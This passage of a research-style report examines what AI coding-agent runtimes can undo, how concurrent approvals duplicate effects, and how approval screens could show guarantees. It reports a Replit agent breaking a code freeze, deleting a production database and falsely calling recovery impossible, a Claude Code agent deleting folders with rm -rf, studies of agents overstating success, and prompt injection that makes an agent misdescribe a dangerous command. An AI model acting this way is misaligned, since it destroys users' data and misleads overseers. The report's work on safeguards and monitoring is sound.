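| Conversation | The messages and tool results that the runtime sends to the model | The runtime deletes the later messages |
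| Files | Code and documents in the project folder | A copy from before the change |
| The runtime's own records | Saved history, checkpoints, schedules | Records that are complete and that the runtime reads correctly |
| Outside world | Databases, sent email, running programs | Help from another system, if going back is possible at all |

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, makes a similar distinction. The conversation can always be rewound because it is only text, but some of the agent's actions on its surroundings can't be remedied, or can be remedied only with great effort or expense.

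Restoring only part of an agent's environment can cause new faults. Suppose an agent changes a web server's settings file and restarts the server. If the operator then restores the file, the server keeps running with the agent's settings until someone restarts it. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes this problem in two research agents that reset their files with Git, a version-control program, but leave running programs as they are. Agents also install software and fill databases. *Returning to Development States* (2026) proposes saving the whole machine so that these can be restored too, though that still can't undo an email the agent has sent.

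A rewind can also fail to restore some of the runtime's own stored data. Google's Agent Development Kit can rewind a session, but *ChronoMem* (2026) notes that this leaves data stored for the user or the whole application unchanged. If the agent saved a wrong preference there, the preference would remain after the conversation that produced it was rewound.

### What Claude Code saves

Claude Code creates a checkpoint each time the operator sends a prompt. To go back, the operator types "/rewind", picks an earlier prompt and chooses whether to restore the code, the conversation or both. Two other options summarize part of the conversation without changing any files.

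Each prompt creates a checkpoint, so a night's work that began with a single prompt has only one restore point, at the start. If the agent edits files well for six hours and then damages one, restoring the code discards all six hours of edits.

The checkpoints also expire. According to Anthropic's manual, Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. The operator can still select a checkpoint whose snapshots are gone, but the rewind may fail with the message "No files were restored".

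The table combines Anthropic's manual with the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

| Change | Does restoring the code undo it? |
|---|---|
| An edit with the agent's file-editing tools | Yes |
| A shell command's change to a file those tools never edited | No |
| An edit by a sub-agent | Usually not |
| An edit by the operator or another session | Normally not, unless this session edited the same file |
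| A change to a linked file, one that the system can reach by more than one path | No, but the runtime shows how many such files it skipped |
| A sent message or code pushed to a server | No |

Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's toolkit get a narrower feature with the same name. It restores files but not the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, and works only if the developer has switched it on.

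### An edit and a deletion

Suppose an operator asks Claude Code to tidy a project. The agent uses its editing tool to change a timeout in `settings.py` from 30 seconds to 60. It then runs the shell command `rm notes.md` to delete a file it has not touched before. The operator doesn't like the result and rewinds to the prompt that started the tidying.

| The operator's choice | `settings.py` | `notes.md` | The conversation |
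|---|---|---|---|
| Restore code and conversation | 30 seconds | Still gone | Ends before the tidying |
| Restore code | 30 seconds | Still gone | Still describes both changes |
| Restore conversation | 60 seconds | Still gone | Ends before the tidying |

The first choice looks the most complete, but it is the most likely to mislead. It returns the timeout to 30 and removes any mention of tidying from the conversation, so nothing reminds the operator or the model that a file is missing. The second choice at least leaves the `rm` command in the conversation.

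If the agent had only run `rm`, the menu would not have offered to restore code, because the checkpoint would contain no changes to reverse. An operator might take the missing option as a warning. In the mixed case, the option appears but restores only one of the two files. Anthropic's manual describes a warning for linked files that a restore skips, but none for files that a shell command deleted.

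If the agent had edited `notes.md` with its editing tool earlier in the session, rewinding after the same command should bring the file back. The runtime would already have been tracking the file, and the *Handbook* states that Claude Code then tracks later shell changes to it too. The operator therefore has to know each file's history to predict what a rewind will do.

Yan describes a much larger loss of this kind. A Claude Code agent tried to move some folders, but the move failed because the destination was not empty. The agent then ran `rm -rf` on the originals, a command that deletes folders and everything in them. The user lost five project directories and had no backup. Earlier in the session, the agent had moved things to the trash, where the user could have retrieved them. This is the user's own account, and nobody else reproduced it.

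Cline, another coding agent, would have restored both files in the tidying example. Cline's *Checkpoints* explains that the runtime copies the state of the project's files into a hidden Git repository after every tool use, including shell commands, so it can restore a file regardless of which tool changed it. If one prompt leads to 40 tool calls, Cline has 40 restore points and Claude Code has one. Saving them can slow Cline down in very large projects. Cline's restore menu has nearly the same three choices as Claude Code's, so an operator who switches between the products could easily expect both to restore the same changes.

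Cline's checkpoints restore only files and messages, so they can't undo a command that empties a remote database or publishes unfinished code. Cline's manual claims that with checkpoints the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero", and suggests letting the agent run edits and commands without approval. This is reasonable advice for changes to project files, but an operator who turns off approvals because everything seems reversible removes the only check on commands that can't be undone.

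### The Replit database

In July 2025 an agent deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who then got a false answer about whether he could recover it. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, and was building an app for it on Replit, a service where an agent writes and runs software that people describe.

He had declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was to change nothing. The agent still deleted the app's production database, which held the real data. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports the loss of 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

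Lemkin's freeze was a written instruction. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and concludes that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. On July 20 Lemkin posted that the agent had broken the freeze again within seconds of his complaint. The preview and live versions of the app also shared a single database, so the agent's experiments ran on real records. His company had assumed the two versions used separate databases.

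Lemkin then asked about recovery. According to his July 19 post, the agent replied that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune describes the recovery as manual, which may only mean that Lemkin started it himself.

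The Stack, a technology news site, found the correct answer in Replit's public quick-start guide, which stated that a rollback also reverses "any database changes". TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database* reports that Masad confirmed Replit had backups and a one-click restore. Lemkin had announced the deletion on July 18, so the false answer delayed him by about a day at most. Someone who believed it could have started rebuilding the data by hand.

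### Why an agent can be wrong about its own runtime

A model's answer about its runtime comes from its training and the text in its context window. Whether a backup exists depends on the runtime's storage, and the model has no information about that storage unless the runtime describes it in the prompt or the agent looks it up with a tool. SaaStr says Replit's agent had no access to the documentation on backups and rollback. Replit (2025) had also introduced new ways to browse a project's history only two months earlier, and these would be missing from the training data of a model trained before then.

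Researchers have mostly studied a different kind of false report, in which agents misdescribe their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent's claims with the record of its tool calls. That record is already in the agent's context, so an agent that makes a false claim has misreported information it had. Replit's agent may have had no relevant information, so it could have given Lemkin the wrong answer even if it always described its own work accurately.

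Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 reported failures, including agents misrepresenting their actions. Complaints are a poor guide to agents' false statements about the runtime, because a user who believes an agent's claim that no rollback exists has no reason to complain about it. In a separate part of the study, 73 experienced users rated the most severe kinds of failure as the hardest to notice.

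When agents report falsely on their work, they are often too optimistic, but they can also be too pessimistic, so an operator can't correct for false reports by always assuming optimism. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it studied overstated success. In one case, the agent reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but it had pushed the code to a different branch from the one the operator needed. Replit's agent, by contrast, described a recoverable loss as permanent.

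The agent's explanation of the deletion deserves the same doubt. It wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty query results, and both Fortune and SaaStr repeat this. But the agent gave this explanation afterwards, in reply to an angry question, and neither account includes a log to confirm it.

Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. This is a weak test, because the model would answer from the same context plus the operator's doubts. It is safer for the operator to open the list of restore points, or to have the agent run a command that lists the backups and read the command's output directly. Replit now lets people browse an earlier version of a live database without changing the current one.

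After the incident, Replit separated test databases from live ones and gave the agent access to its documentation. This should improve the agent's answers, but Replit's pages have contradicted each other. A mid-2026 version of *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* stated that a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user selects it. According to Replit's newer *Data Recovery*, a rollback always returns the test database to its earlier state along with the code. An agent that had read only the older page could assure an operator that their test data were safe, and the rollback would then erase them.

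Rolling back to a checkpoint no longer affects the production database, so the 2025 incident is now a misleading guide to recovering live data. Part of what the agent told Lemkin then would be true today. To restore the database, the operator has to use a separate tool, which by default can return it to any second of the past seven days. An operator who believed an agent's claim that recovery was impossible and waited eight days would no longer be able to recover the data, unless they had also scheduled daily backups and kept them for longer.

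Restoring the code and the live database separately can also leave them mismatched. Suppose the agent adds a phone-number column to the live database and publishes code that reads it. If the operator restores only the database, the code will look for a column that no longer exists. Replit tells operators to restore the database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again. Restoring the database also removes whatever customers entered after the chosen moment, such as new orders, but it can't reverse their card payments.

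### When the runtime's own records disagree

The screen can look as though someone has rewound a session when nobody has. Yan examined several reports about the Codex desktop app in which a user resumed an interrupted task and the displayed history jumped back to an older turn. The later work was finished and still in the saved transcript on disk. A user who trusted the screen might have asked the agent to redo it.

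This happened because some records of the user's usage limits contained the value 82.0, and the decoder rejected the decimal. When a task resumes, the app reads its saved records backward, and it silently skipped any it couldn't decode. If record 57 was one of these, for example, the app would skip it, find record 56 and number the next record 57 again. Once two records shared a number, the displayed history stopped advancing.

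One user compiled the relevant code and showed that a decimal value caused the repeated number and a whole number did not. Yan then confirmed the mechanism in the source code. The report with this evidence included a disclosure that an agent had written it, but that did not matter for the diagnosis because anyone could check it against the code. Lemkin, by contrast, could rely only on what the agent told him until he tried the rollback.

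OpenAI's developers merged a fix on September 2, 2026, with a test for this case. Yan did not establish whether it had reached users by September 8, when the study stopped collecting data. The fix prevents new cases but does not repair histories that are already stuck. Affected users had no supported way to repair these, so they edited the saved files by hand.

Another user of the same app had the reverse problem: newer work did seem to be missing. After an unexpected shutdown, they resumed the session, finished the task and carried on. Two restarts later, the newer conversation was gone and an old checkpoint had reappeared with a "Continue" button. The user did not press it. Continuing might have repeated any real effects the old step had the first time, as Khan's tests show can happen in several toolkits.

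Yan observes that this user had gone from asking how to undo something to asking which version of the state was real. The button didn't show what it would run, so to find out, the user would have had to compare the checkpoint with the files and any outside systems the agent had changed. Such checking takes time. In the 19 episodes in the study where the reports describe the recovery work, Yan rated it low in one, moderate in 11, and high or extreme in seven. Yan chose well-documented failures, so easy recoveries are probably underrepresented.

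## What goes wrong when several things run at once?

People tend to picture an agent as a single worker that does one thing at a time, and an approval as permission for one action. The first belief is true within a single OpenClaw session, where OpenClaw guarantees only one run at a time, but separate sessions run in parallel. On a computer with eight processor threads, the default limit is 32 sessions at once, and each can have eight sub-agents. For example, a cleanup job scheduled for 2 a.m. and a chat on the operator's phone can be separate sessions using the same mailbox at the same time.

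The second belief fails when two programs handle the same approval at the same time.

### Two answers to one question

Suppose an agent asks whether to refund a customer $20. The operator presses "approve" on a phone, sees nothing happen, and presses it again on a laptop. A different program on the company's server receives each approval, and the refund takes three seconds.

| | 0 s | 0.5 s | 3 s | 3.5 s |
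|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | Reads "not yet approved", starts the refund | | Records "approved" | |
| Program B | | Reads "not yet approved", starts the refund | | Records "approved" |

Each program checks before it acts, but B checks before A has recorded anything. The customer receives $40. Database engineers call this a lost update, because B's record replaces A's and only one approval remains on file.

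Khan had found that LangGraph ignores a second copy of an answer once the run has finished. Khan then tested copies that arrive together, by having two programs that shared a database answer the same waiting question at the same instant. The approved effect happened twice in all ten trials, and neither program reported an error. An effect placed before the question happened only once. Switching to PostgreSQL, a database server built for many simultaneous users, made no difference. When the two programs gave different answers, LangGraph acted on both. If a manager changed a refund to $12 while a colleague approved $10, the company could pay $22.

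Khan then used between two and 16 programs and spread their answers over up to 25 milliseconds. Across 400 trials, the approved effect should have happened 400 times, but it happened 2,628 times. The programs delivered 2,640 answers, and all but 12 triggered the effect. When 16 programs started together, the effect happened 16 times in every trial.

A smaller cloud computer with a single processor gave nearly the same result, with 1,342 effects in 320 trials. It runs one program at a time and switches between programs every few milliseconds, so the fault probably doesn't need two programs to run at exactly the same moment.

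### How long the window stays open

LangGraph records in the background that it has used an answer, while the approved step is already running. That record becomes final only when the step ends. Until then, any other program that loads the run finds the question still open.

Khan tested this explanation by adding a delay to the approved step to simulate a call to a model or a payment company. Four programs answered each question at random moments within a set period. The table shows the average number of times the effect happened, which should always be one.

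| Length of the delay | All at once | Within 0.1 s | Within 0.5 s | Within 1 s | Within 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Without a delay, answers had to arrive almost together to cause much duplication, but with a two-second delay, all four took effect even when spread over a full second.

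Khan saw the same pattern with programs on two computers far apart. When the approved step lasted five seconds, the second answer arrived up to 1.9 seconds after the first, and the effect happened twice in each of the ten trials. In an earlier round with a two-second step, the distant computer took so long to connect that its answer arrived after the step had finished and did nothing, again in all ten trials.

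A slow step is therefore risky because it leaves more time for a second answer to get through and gives the operator a reason to press the button again. If the approved step has a model write a letter before sending it, a second answer could get through for as long as the writing takes.

The operator would not find the duplicate in LangGraph's history. After two simultaneous answers, the saved state contained a single outcome. Only Khan's separate count showed both effects, as with CrewAI's repeated step.

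### Claiming the approval first

The fix is to check and record in a single operation, which engineers call atomic because nothing can happen in the middle of it. Before acting, each program tries to add a row to a shared table. The row is labeled with the run and the checkpoint where the run paused, and the database allows only one row with that label. The program that adds the row may proceed, and the other gets an error.

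Khan's first version made this claim when LangGraph saved the answer. It failed in every trial because LangGraph saves in the background, and the slower program got an error only after it had caused the duplicate effect. Khan then moved the claim to the point where LangGraph loads the paused run, before the approved step begins. With this change, the effect happened once per trial in ten trials on each of two databases, and in ten trials with programs on two computers. Each time, LangGraph blocked the other program before its step started.

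With this repair, displaying a paused run can use up its approval, because LangGraph loads the run the same way whether a program is continuing it or only displaying it. Khan discovered this when a test that only inspected a paused run claimed it. A dashboard that lists pending approvals could block all of them. Khan's add-on package therefore leaves the repair off by default, and a developer who turns it on has to mark every request that only reads a run.

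An idempotency key would also stop the second refund if both programs sent the same key to the payment company. Generating a new key for each attempt gives no protection.

### Who would send two answers?

An approval request can get two answers if an operator double-clicks, answers on two devices, or shares the approval queue with a colleague. Even a single click can send two answers, because an app that gets no reply in time may automatically repeat its request. Khan treats such a retry like any other duplicate answer, which is harmless if it arrives after the run has finished but dangerous if it arrives during the approved step.

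The tests show that duplication is nearly certain once two answers reach separate programs within the window, but Khan doesn't estimate how often answers arrive that way. All the tests used several programs sharing one database, which is common for a web service with many users. Someone running a single LangGraph program on a laptop isn't in that situation.

The manuals for other runtimes describe some protection. According to OpenClaw's manual, if a chat service redelivers a message that the runtime has already taken up, the effects do not repeat. If OpenClaw loses the confirmation of an answer to an agent's question, the manual adds, it does not resend the answer. It reports the outcome as uncertain and tells the operator to check the conversation before trying again. Khan did not test OpenClaw, so his work does not confirm either claim.

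### A retry after a false error

A second request can do damage even when it comes well after the first. In the Codex case from Yan's study, a false error led to a retry of a change that had already gone through. Yan rates the cause as confirmed in the source code, so this is one of the study's better-supported cases.

In software with several components, an error may mean only that one of them did not receive confirmation from another. The safe response is to check what the agent was changing, such as the file or the customer's account, before asking for the change again. Yan also wants agents to mark a retried change as a retry, so that it can't duplicate the first attempt.

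### Several agents in one folder

Lost updates can happen with files too. *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on coordinating agents, describes how one agent's change can silently overwrite another's when both agents start from the same version of shared data, even though each change is valid. For example, two agents might open the same settings file. One adds a time limit and saves. The other adds a language option to the copy it read earlier and saves the whole file, which removes the time limit.

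Many developers try to prevent this by giving each agent a different part of the project. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people who run coding agents in parallel, 11 of 14 participants split up their code and tasks this way. Two kept parallel agents in entirely separate projects, while another let the work overlap and resolved the conflicts later. Dividing the files helps less than it seems to, because agents still need some of the same files. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) points out that an agent may read or edit a shared file outside its own part. Its proposed system accepts an edit only if every file the agent has read is still unchanged.

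Another solution is a Git worktree, a second working folder for the same project with its own files and branch. Two agents in separate worktrees can't overwrite each other's edits by saving the same file. Whether an agent gets its own worktree depends on how the operator starts it. The table is based on Anthropic's current manual for Claude Code.

| How the agents run | Does each have its own copy of the files? |
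|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions in the same folder | No |
| Sessions started with the worktree option | Yes |
| Sessions sent off from the "agent view" screen | Yes, before they edit anything |
| Sub-agents | Only if the operator asks or the sub-agent's settings require it |
| Agent teams, an experimental feature | No, so the operator has to divide the files |

An operator who has watched sessions from agent view work side by side without trouble could easily expect the same of an agent team.

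### What a worktree doesn't separate

Claude Code stops an agent in a worktree from using its editing tools on the project's main folder. It also blocks commands that run in that folder or point Git at it. But it does not track which files a shell command writes, so these checks don't stop an agent from using `cp` to replace a file in the main folder. Anthropic leaves such commands to the operator's ordinary permission and sandbox settings. Claude Code's rewind feature has a similar gap with shell commands.

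Approvals also carry over between worktrees. If the operator answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a shell command in one worktree, Claude Code normally saves that answer for the whole project. The approval then applies in the main folder and every other worktree, even after the operator deletes the worktree where they gave it. On Windows and in some other cases, it applies only to the original worktree. An operator might permanently approve a script that resets a test database, intending this for one experiment, and so let every other agent on the project run it without asking.

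*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns that worktrees isolate code but not the running software, so parallel agents still share databases, outside services and network ports unless someone separates those too. If one agent resets the database while another is testing against it, the second agent's tests may fail for reasons that appear nowhere in its own worktree.

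A new worktree may also lack the operator's unpublished work, because Claude Code by default starts it from the main branch on the remote server. An operator who asks sub-agents in worktrees to check this morning's changes may get a report on code that doesn't include them. A setting makes new worktrees start from the current work instead.

### How often parallel changes collide

With worktrees, if two branches change the same lines, Git reports a conflict when someone merges them, and a person or an agent has to resolve it. That takes work, but it is better than a silent overwrite.

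A pull request is a proposed set of changes waiting for someone to merge it. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) found that 79% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's in the same project. They then tried to merge one such pair from each of 747 projects, and could test 716 of the pairs.

| Who wrote the two pull requests | Pairs tested | Pairs that conflicted |
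|---|---|---|
| The same agent product, such as Codex twice | 601 | 19.8% |
| Two different products | 115 | 41.7% |

In about 27% of the conflict reports, one side had edited a file that the other had deleted. In another 15%, both had created the same file with different contents. The two rows come from different sets of projects, so the gap between them may have little to do with mixing products. The data end in July 2025. Also, two pull requests can be open at the same time even if the agents worked days apart.

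*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested whether agents' pull requests conflict with the project's existing code. Of the 107,026 that could be tested, 27.7% did. The conflict rate rose with the size of the change, from about 10% for changes of around two lines to nearly 30% for changes of around 25. The sample excludes every pull request that people had successfully merged, so 27.7% is probably too high for agents' work in general.

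### Changes that merge cleanly and still fail

Git compares text, so it misses changes that contradict each other in different places. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a shop's price list. One agent speeds up the shop by keeping a copy of each price in memory, and makes the existing update function discard the copy when a price changes. A second agent, which can't see this work, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict. The shop then uses the new function to lower a price from $100 to $80, but customers still see $100 because the function doesn't discard the old copy.

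Xia and colleagues tested how often two code changes that work separately fail when combined, using tasks from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. They had agents redo 417 pairs of related changes that developers had already merged, and only one of 834 runs produced such a failure. They then built tasks in which one change deliberately altered something the other relied on, for instance by renaming a function, and 105 of 108 runs failed.

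Neither result measures the rate in everyday work. Developers had probably made the merged changes compatible during review, which would make the first figure too low. The researchers designed the second set of tasks to fail. Nobody has yet measured parallel agents' work before review.

A short message describing the other agent's change rescued 89 of the 108 runs. But the researchers wrote each message from a finished change. Two agents working at the same time could describe only their plans and half-finished code.

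Operators who think of agents as working one at a time are assuming serializability, the database term for a guarantee that parallel jobs give the same result as running them one after another in some order. If the shop's agents had run in turn, the second would have seen the stored prices and could have discarded them. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that merging separate copies at the end does not provide this guarantee. Running the agents in turn does, but it loses the speed that was the reason for using several. *CoAgent* proposes that when something an agent has read changes, the agent should review its actions and redo only those that depended on the old version. If another agent has only added a line to a log file, there is nothing to redo.

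## How could a runtime show what it guarantees?

In many of the failures described so far, the runtime had the information the operator lacked, such as which messages were waiting, which schedule was still active or which steps had finished. Yan draws three design requirements from the 30 episodes and presents them as ideas to test. Operators should be able to see what each permission covers, what a stop has actually done, and which version of their work a recovery restores.

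### When the operator hands over the task

Before the run starts, the operator needs to know what will enforce each rule. Yan wants the interface to show which component enforces a limit, which actions the limit covers, how long it lasts, and what can disable or bypass it. For the overnight inbox, the screen might list two rules like this.

| Rule | What applies it | What it covers | What can defeat it |
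|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask before deleting", set as a permission rule | The runtime's code | Delete requests through the mail connector, until the operator removes the rule | A script or a second agent that reaches the mailbox another way |
| "Leave personal letters alone", typed into the task | The model, which may not follow it | Whatever the model takes to be a personal letter | Compaction, or a later message that seems to overrule it |

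A list of active rules doesn't show that the runtime enforces them. The Gemini CLI user could see 14 deny rules listed as active, but the runtime never applied them to shell commands. Yan therefore asks for a visible record that a check ran at the moment of the action, and for a safe default when the runtime can't determine whether a control is working. The record could be a count of the commands checked. Seeing "shell commands checked: 0" after the agent had run a dozen of them would have warned the user.

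A permission can also be much broader than the operator intended. Many runtimes offer only "allow once" or "always allow" for a whole MCP tool. An operator who chooses "always allow" so that the agent can email a brochure has also let it send any file to anyone. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and offers narrower choices. It describes each request by where the data come from, where they go, how sensitive they are and what the action does. A request goes through without a prompt only if an earlier permission covers it on all four counts. If the operator has allowed searches of a sales folder, the next search there needs no approval, but a search of the whole home directory does.

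The team tested ConLeash on its own benchmark of 984 recorded sequences of tool calls. ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless requests through without asking and caught 99.4% of requests that went beyond what the user had allowed. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such requests. In a trial with 16 people, participants granted ConLeash's narrower standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted standing permission for a whole tool under ordinary prompts, and 15 preferred ConLeash. Their preference doesn't show that they knew what they had allowed. In the earlier permissions experiment with 113 people, those who set standing rules blocked less overreach than those who decided on each action individually.

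### What a tool's label promises

Such a display could use four labels that MCP servers can already attach to each tool they offer (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Label | What it describes | Assumed if the label is missing | What a runtime might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Whether the tool changes anything | It does | Skip the approval prompt for read-only tools |
| Destructive | Whether its changes can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | They can | Show a warning first |
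| Idempotent | Whether calling it again with the same inputs is safe | It isn't | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | Whether it deals with outside systems or people | It does | Treat its output with suspicion |

The assumptions for missing labels are cautious, but many servers ship without labels, and runtimes vary in how strictly they apply those assumptions. As of March 2026, no MCP client showed the labels in its approval prompts.

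All four labels are hints, and nothing in the protocol stops a server from labeling a tool read-only and deleting files with it. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a manual page for developers, tells them never to base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server. Even a correct "idempotent" label describes only the tool, so an operator can't tell from it whether the runtime will repeat a call after a crash. The label also covers only repeats with the same inputs, so it gives no protection if the agent looks up the oldest messages again before retrying and gets different ones.

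The MCP maintainers ask whether each proposed label is a hint or a contract. They argue that if a label is useful only when it is true, the guarantee belongs in the runtime or another layer that can enforce it. An operator's screen should distinguish labels from guarantees, for example by showing "the mail service describes this as safe to repeat" for a label and "the runtime will not repeat this" for a guarantee.

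### When the agent asks for approval

In many coding agents, the agent writes the description that the operator reads before approving an action. An attacker who hides instructions in a file or web page can make the agent describe a dangerous command as harmless. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) calls the missing protection consent integrity and defines it by four conditions. A separate program must write the approval text from the real action. The text must include every fact that matters for security. The agent must not be able to alter or answer the approval prompt. Only the exact action the operator approved may run.

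Weng's prototype handles the writing and the last condition, and relies on the rest being in place. In one example, the agent announces "Apply the recommended editor settings", but the disguised command downloads a program from an attacker's server and runs it. The prototype decodes the command and warns that it executes code from the network. It also computes a fingerprint of the approved command and refuses to run any command whose fingerprint differs. If it can't determine what a command does, it marks the command "uninspectable" and asks the operator.

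Weng tested the prototype on two public collections, one of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs and one of everyday command examples.

| What the operator would see | Known abuses (1,330) | Everyday examples (28,798) |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that names a specific danger | 30% | 9% |
| A prompt that marks the command uninspectable | 60% | 87% |
| No prompt | 10% | 4% |

Most abuses and most everyday commands would get the same "uninspectable" label, so the label would do little to help an operator tell them apart. Adding programs to the prototype's trusted list would reduce the number of prompts but let more abuses through, since every abuse that passed silently used a trusted program. Weng's study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how operators would interpret the prompts.

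A command's effect can change between approval and execution, even if its description was accurate when the operator approved it. If an operator approves "delete the 1,200 oldest messages" at 3 a.m. and the agent runs the command at nine, it may delete different messages from the ones the operator approved. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent and proposes a dry run of risky actions, so that the person approves the effect. In this example, the operator would approve a fixed list of 1,200 messages.

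Sometimes earlier steps make a request dangerous. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request looks harmless. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval screens on cases including ones like this. They assigned 20 volunteers to each screen, and each person made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

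| Approval screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Adds the exact file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Adds the user's original instruction and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

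The last screen quotes the original instruction, shows the exact transfer, and states above the buttons that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The user judges whether that breaks the instruction. The statement comes from a monitor that tracks which data went into which file and doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

More than two thirds of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Organizing the facts reduced forbidden approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but that gain is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The volunteers also knew they were reviewing requests, and half of those requests were bad. An operator who meets one bad request in a thousand will probably be less alert. Still, unlike the aviation studies, this experiment compared displays under otherwise equal conditions,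 and its results support showing the operator more than a one-line description.

It also shows that a display is weaker than enforcement. People with the best screen still approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests. In a separate test without people, Hossain and colleagues let the monitor block actions. With blocking, the number of runs in which one agent carried out forbidden effects fell from 52 to 6 of 120, and the number of harmless tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100 of 120. But the monitor needs a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing and the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't evaluate, agents completed only 77% of harmless tasks.

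A runtime should also show the operator why it blocked an action. The Codex users learned very little from "blocked by policy." Yan asks for a stable reason and a button that approves exactly the blocked action.

### After a stop, and before Continue

Adding more stop phrases to a runtime makes it more likely to begin stopping when told to, but the operator still has to find out what the stop left behind. The display below applies Yan's requirements to the overnight inbox. Its numbers are invented, and no study has tested the display.

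```text
INBOX CLEANUP   Stopped by you at 5:20 a.m.
                The agent will start nothing new.

FINISHED
  Filed 6,140 newsletters
  Archived 2,310 receipts

STILL IN PROGRESS
  Moving 1,200 old newsletters to the trash
  (you approved this at 5:14)
  The mail server has confirmed 200.
  The other 1,000 may or may not have moved.    [Check mailbox]

MESSAGES WAITING
  5:17  "Leave personal letters alone"
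  The agent has not received this.

SCHEDULES STILL ACTIVE
  Inbox cleanup, daily at 2:00 a.m.
  Next run: tomorrow                            [Turn off]

IF YOU PRESS CONTINUE
  First:            the agent receives your waiting message
  Will repeat:      the move to the trash, for the same 1,200
                    messages; any already there will stay there
  Will not repeat:  filing newsletters, archiving receipts
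```

Most of these lines need only data that a runtime can keep. The finished actions are those the mail server confirmed, and the unfinished one is a request without a final result. The waiting message is in the queue, and the next run is in the scheduler's records. The runtime must also keep the record of a request it has tried to cancel, but MCP's rules for long tasks allow it to discard that record.

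The wording "may or may not have moved" is deliberately uncertain because the runtime can't determine what another company's server did after the last confirmation. A status of "canceled" could lead the operator to assume that the 1,000 messages are safe. The button checks the mailbox directly.

The line about repeats is the hardest to produce. LangGraph can report that it will run a step again from the beginning, but it can't identify which parts of the developer's function charge a card. It could list the tool calls it recorded during the step's first attempt, if the developer routed them through the runtime. Otherwise it can show only a general warning that the step will restart and may repeat its effects. Code should generate these lines instead of the model, because the model may have as little information about its runtime as Replit's agent did.

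Yan also wants a stop to make a lasting change to the saved state. Otherwise the next message may restart the same problem, as it did for the Codex user whose stalled compaction began again.

### After recovery

After a rewind or restore, the operator needs to know what was restored. Yan says interfaces should separate restoring the conversation from restoring files or outside systems. For the inbox, a truthful message would be "Conversation restored to 2:00 a.m. Mailbox not changed. 1,200 messages are still in the trash."

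When two records conflict, the runtime should show both with their timestamps and indicate which one it will use. The Codex user who found an old checkpoint with a Continue button could not tell which history the app would follow. If a restore drops some safeguards, as CrewAI's does, the runtime should list them on the same screen.

### Promises that a test can check

The usefulness of a display like this depends on the guarantees behind it. Khan argues that each operation in a toolkit should have its guarantees written in a form that a program can test. The table gives examples of such guarantees for the workflows in Khan's study.

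| Operation | Possible promise | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Resume after an approval | Finished steps do not repeat | Approve, then count effects in an outside record |
| Resume after a crash | Finished steps may repeat | Kill the program after each save, resume and count |
| Return to a question and change the answer | The new answer decides | Answer yes, go back, answer no |
| Answer a question twice | The runtime acts once and reports that it refused the second answer | Send two answers at once from two programs |

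The second promise is weak but useful, because a developer who knows about it can add an idempotency key. Khan likewise classes a toolkit as different rather than defective if it documents a weaker rule and follows it.

The tests would have to run on every release. LangGraph's fault with changed answers was present in all five versions that Khan tested, while other faults appeared in one release and were gone a few releases later. The same version can also behave differently in two installations. In Khan's first test, CrewAI seemed to write no checkpoint files under one documented setting. It did write them when Khan repeated the test with a fixed set of supporting packages, so Khan withdrew the finding. A published result should therefore name the exact packages as well as the version.

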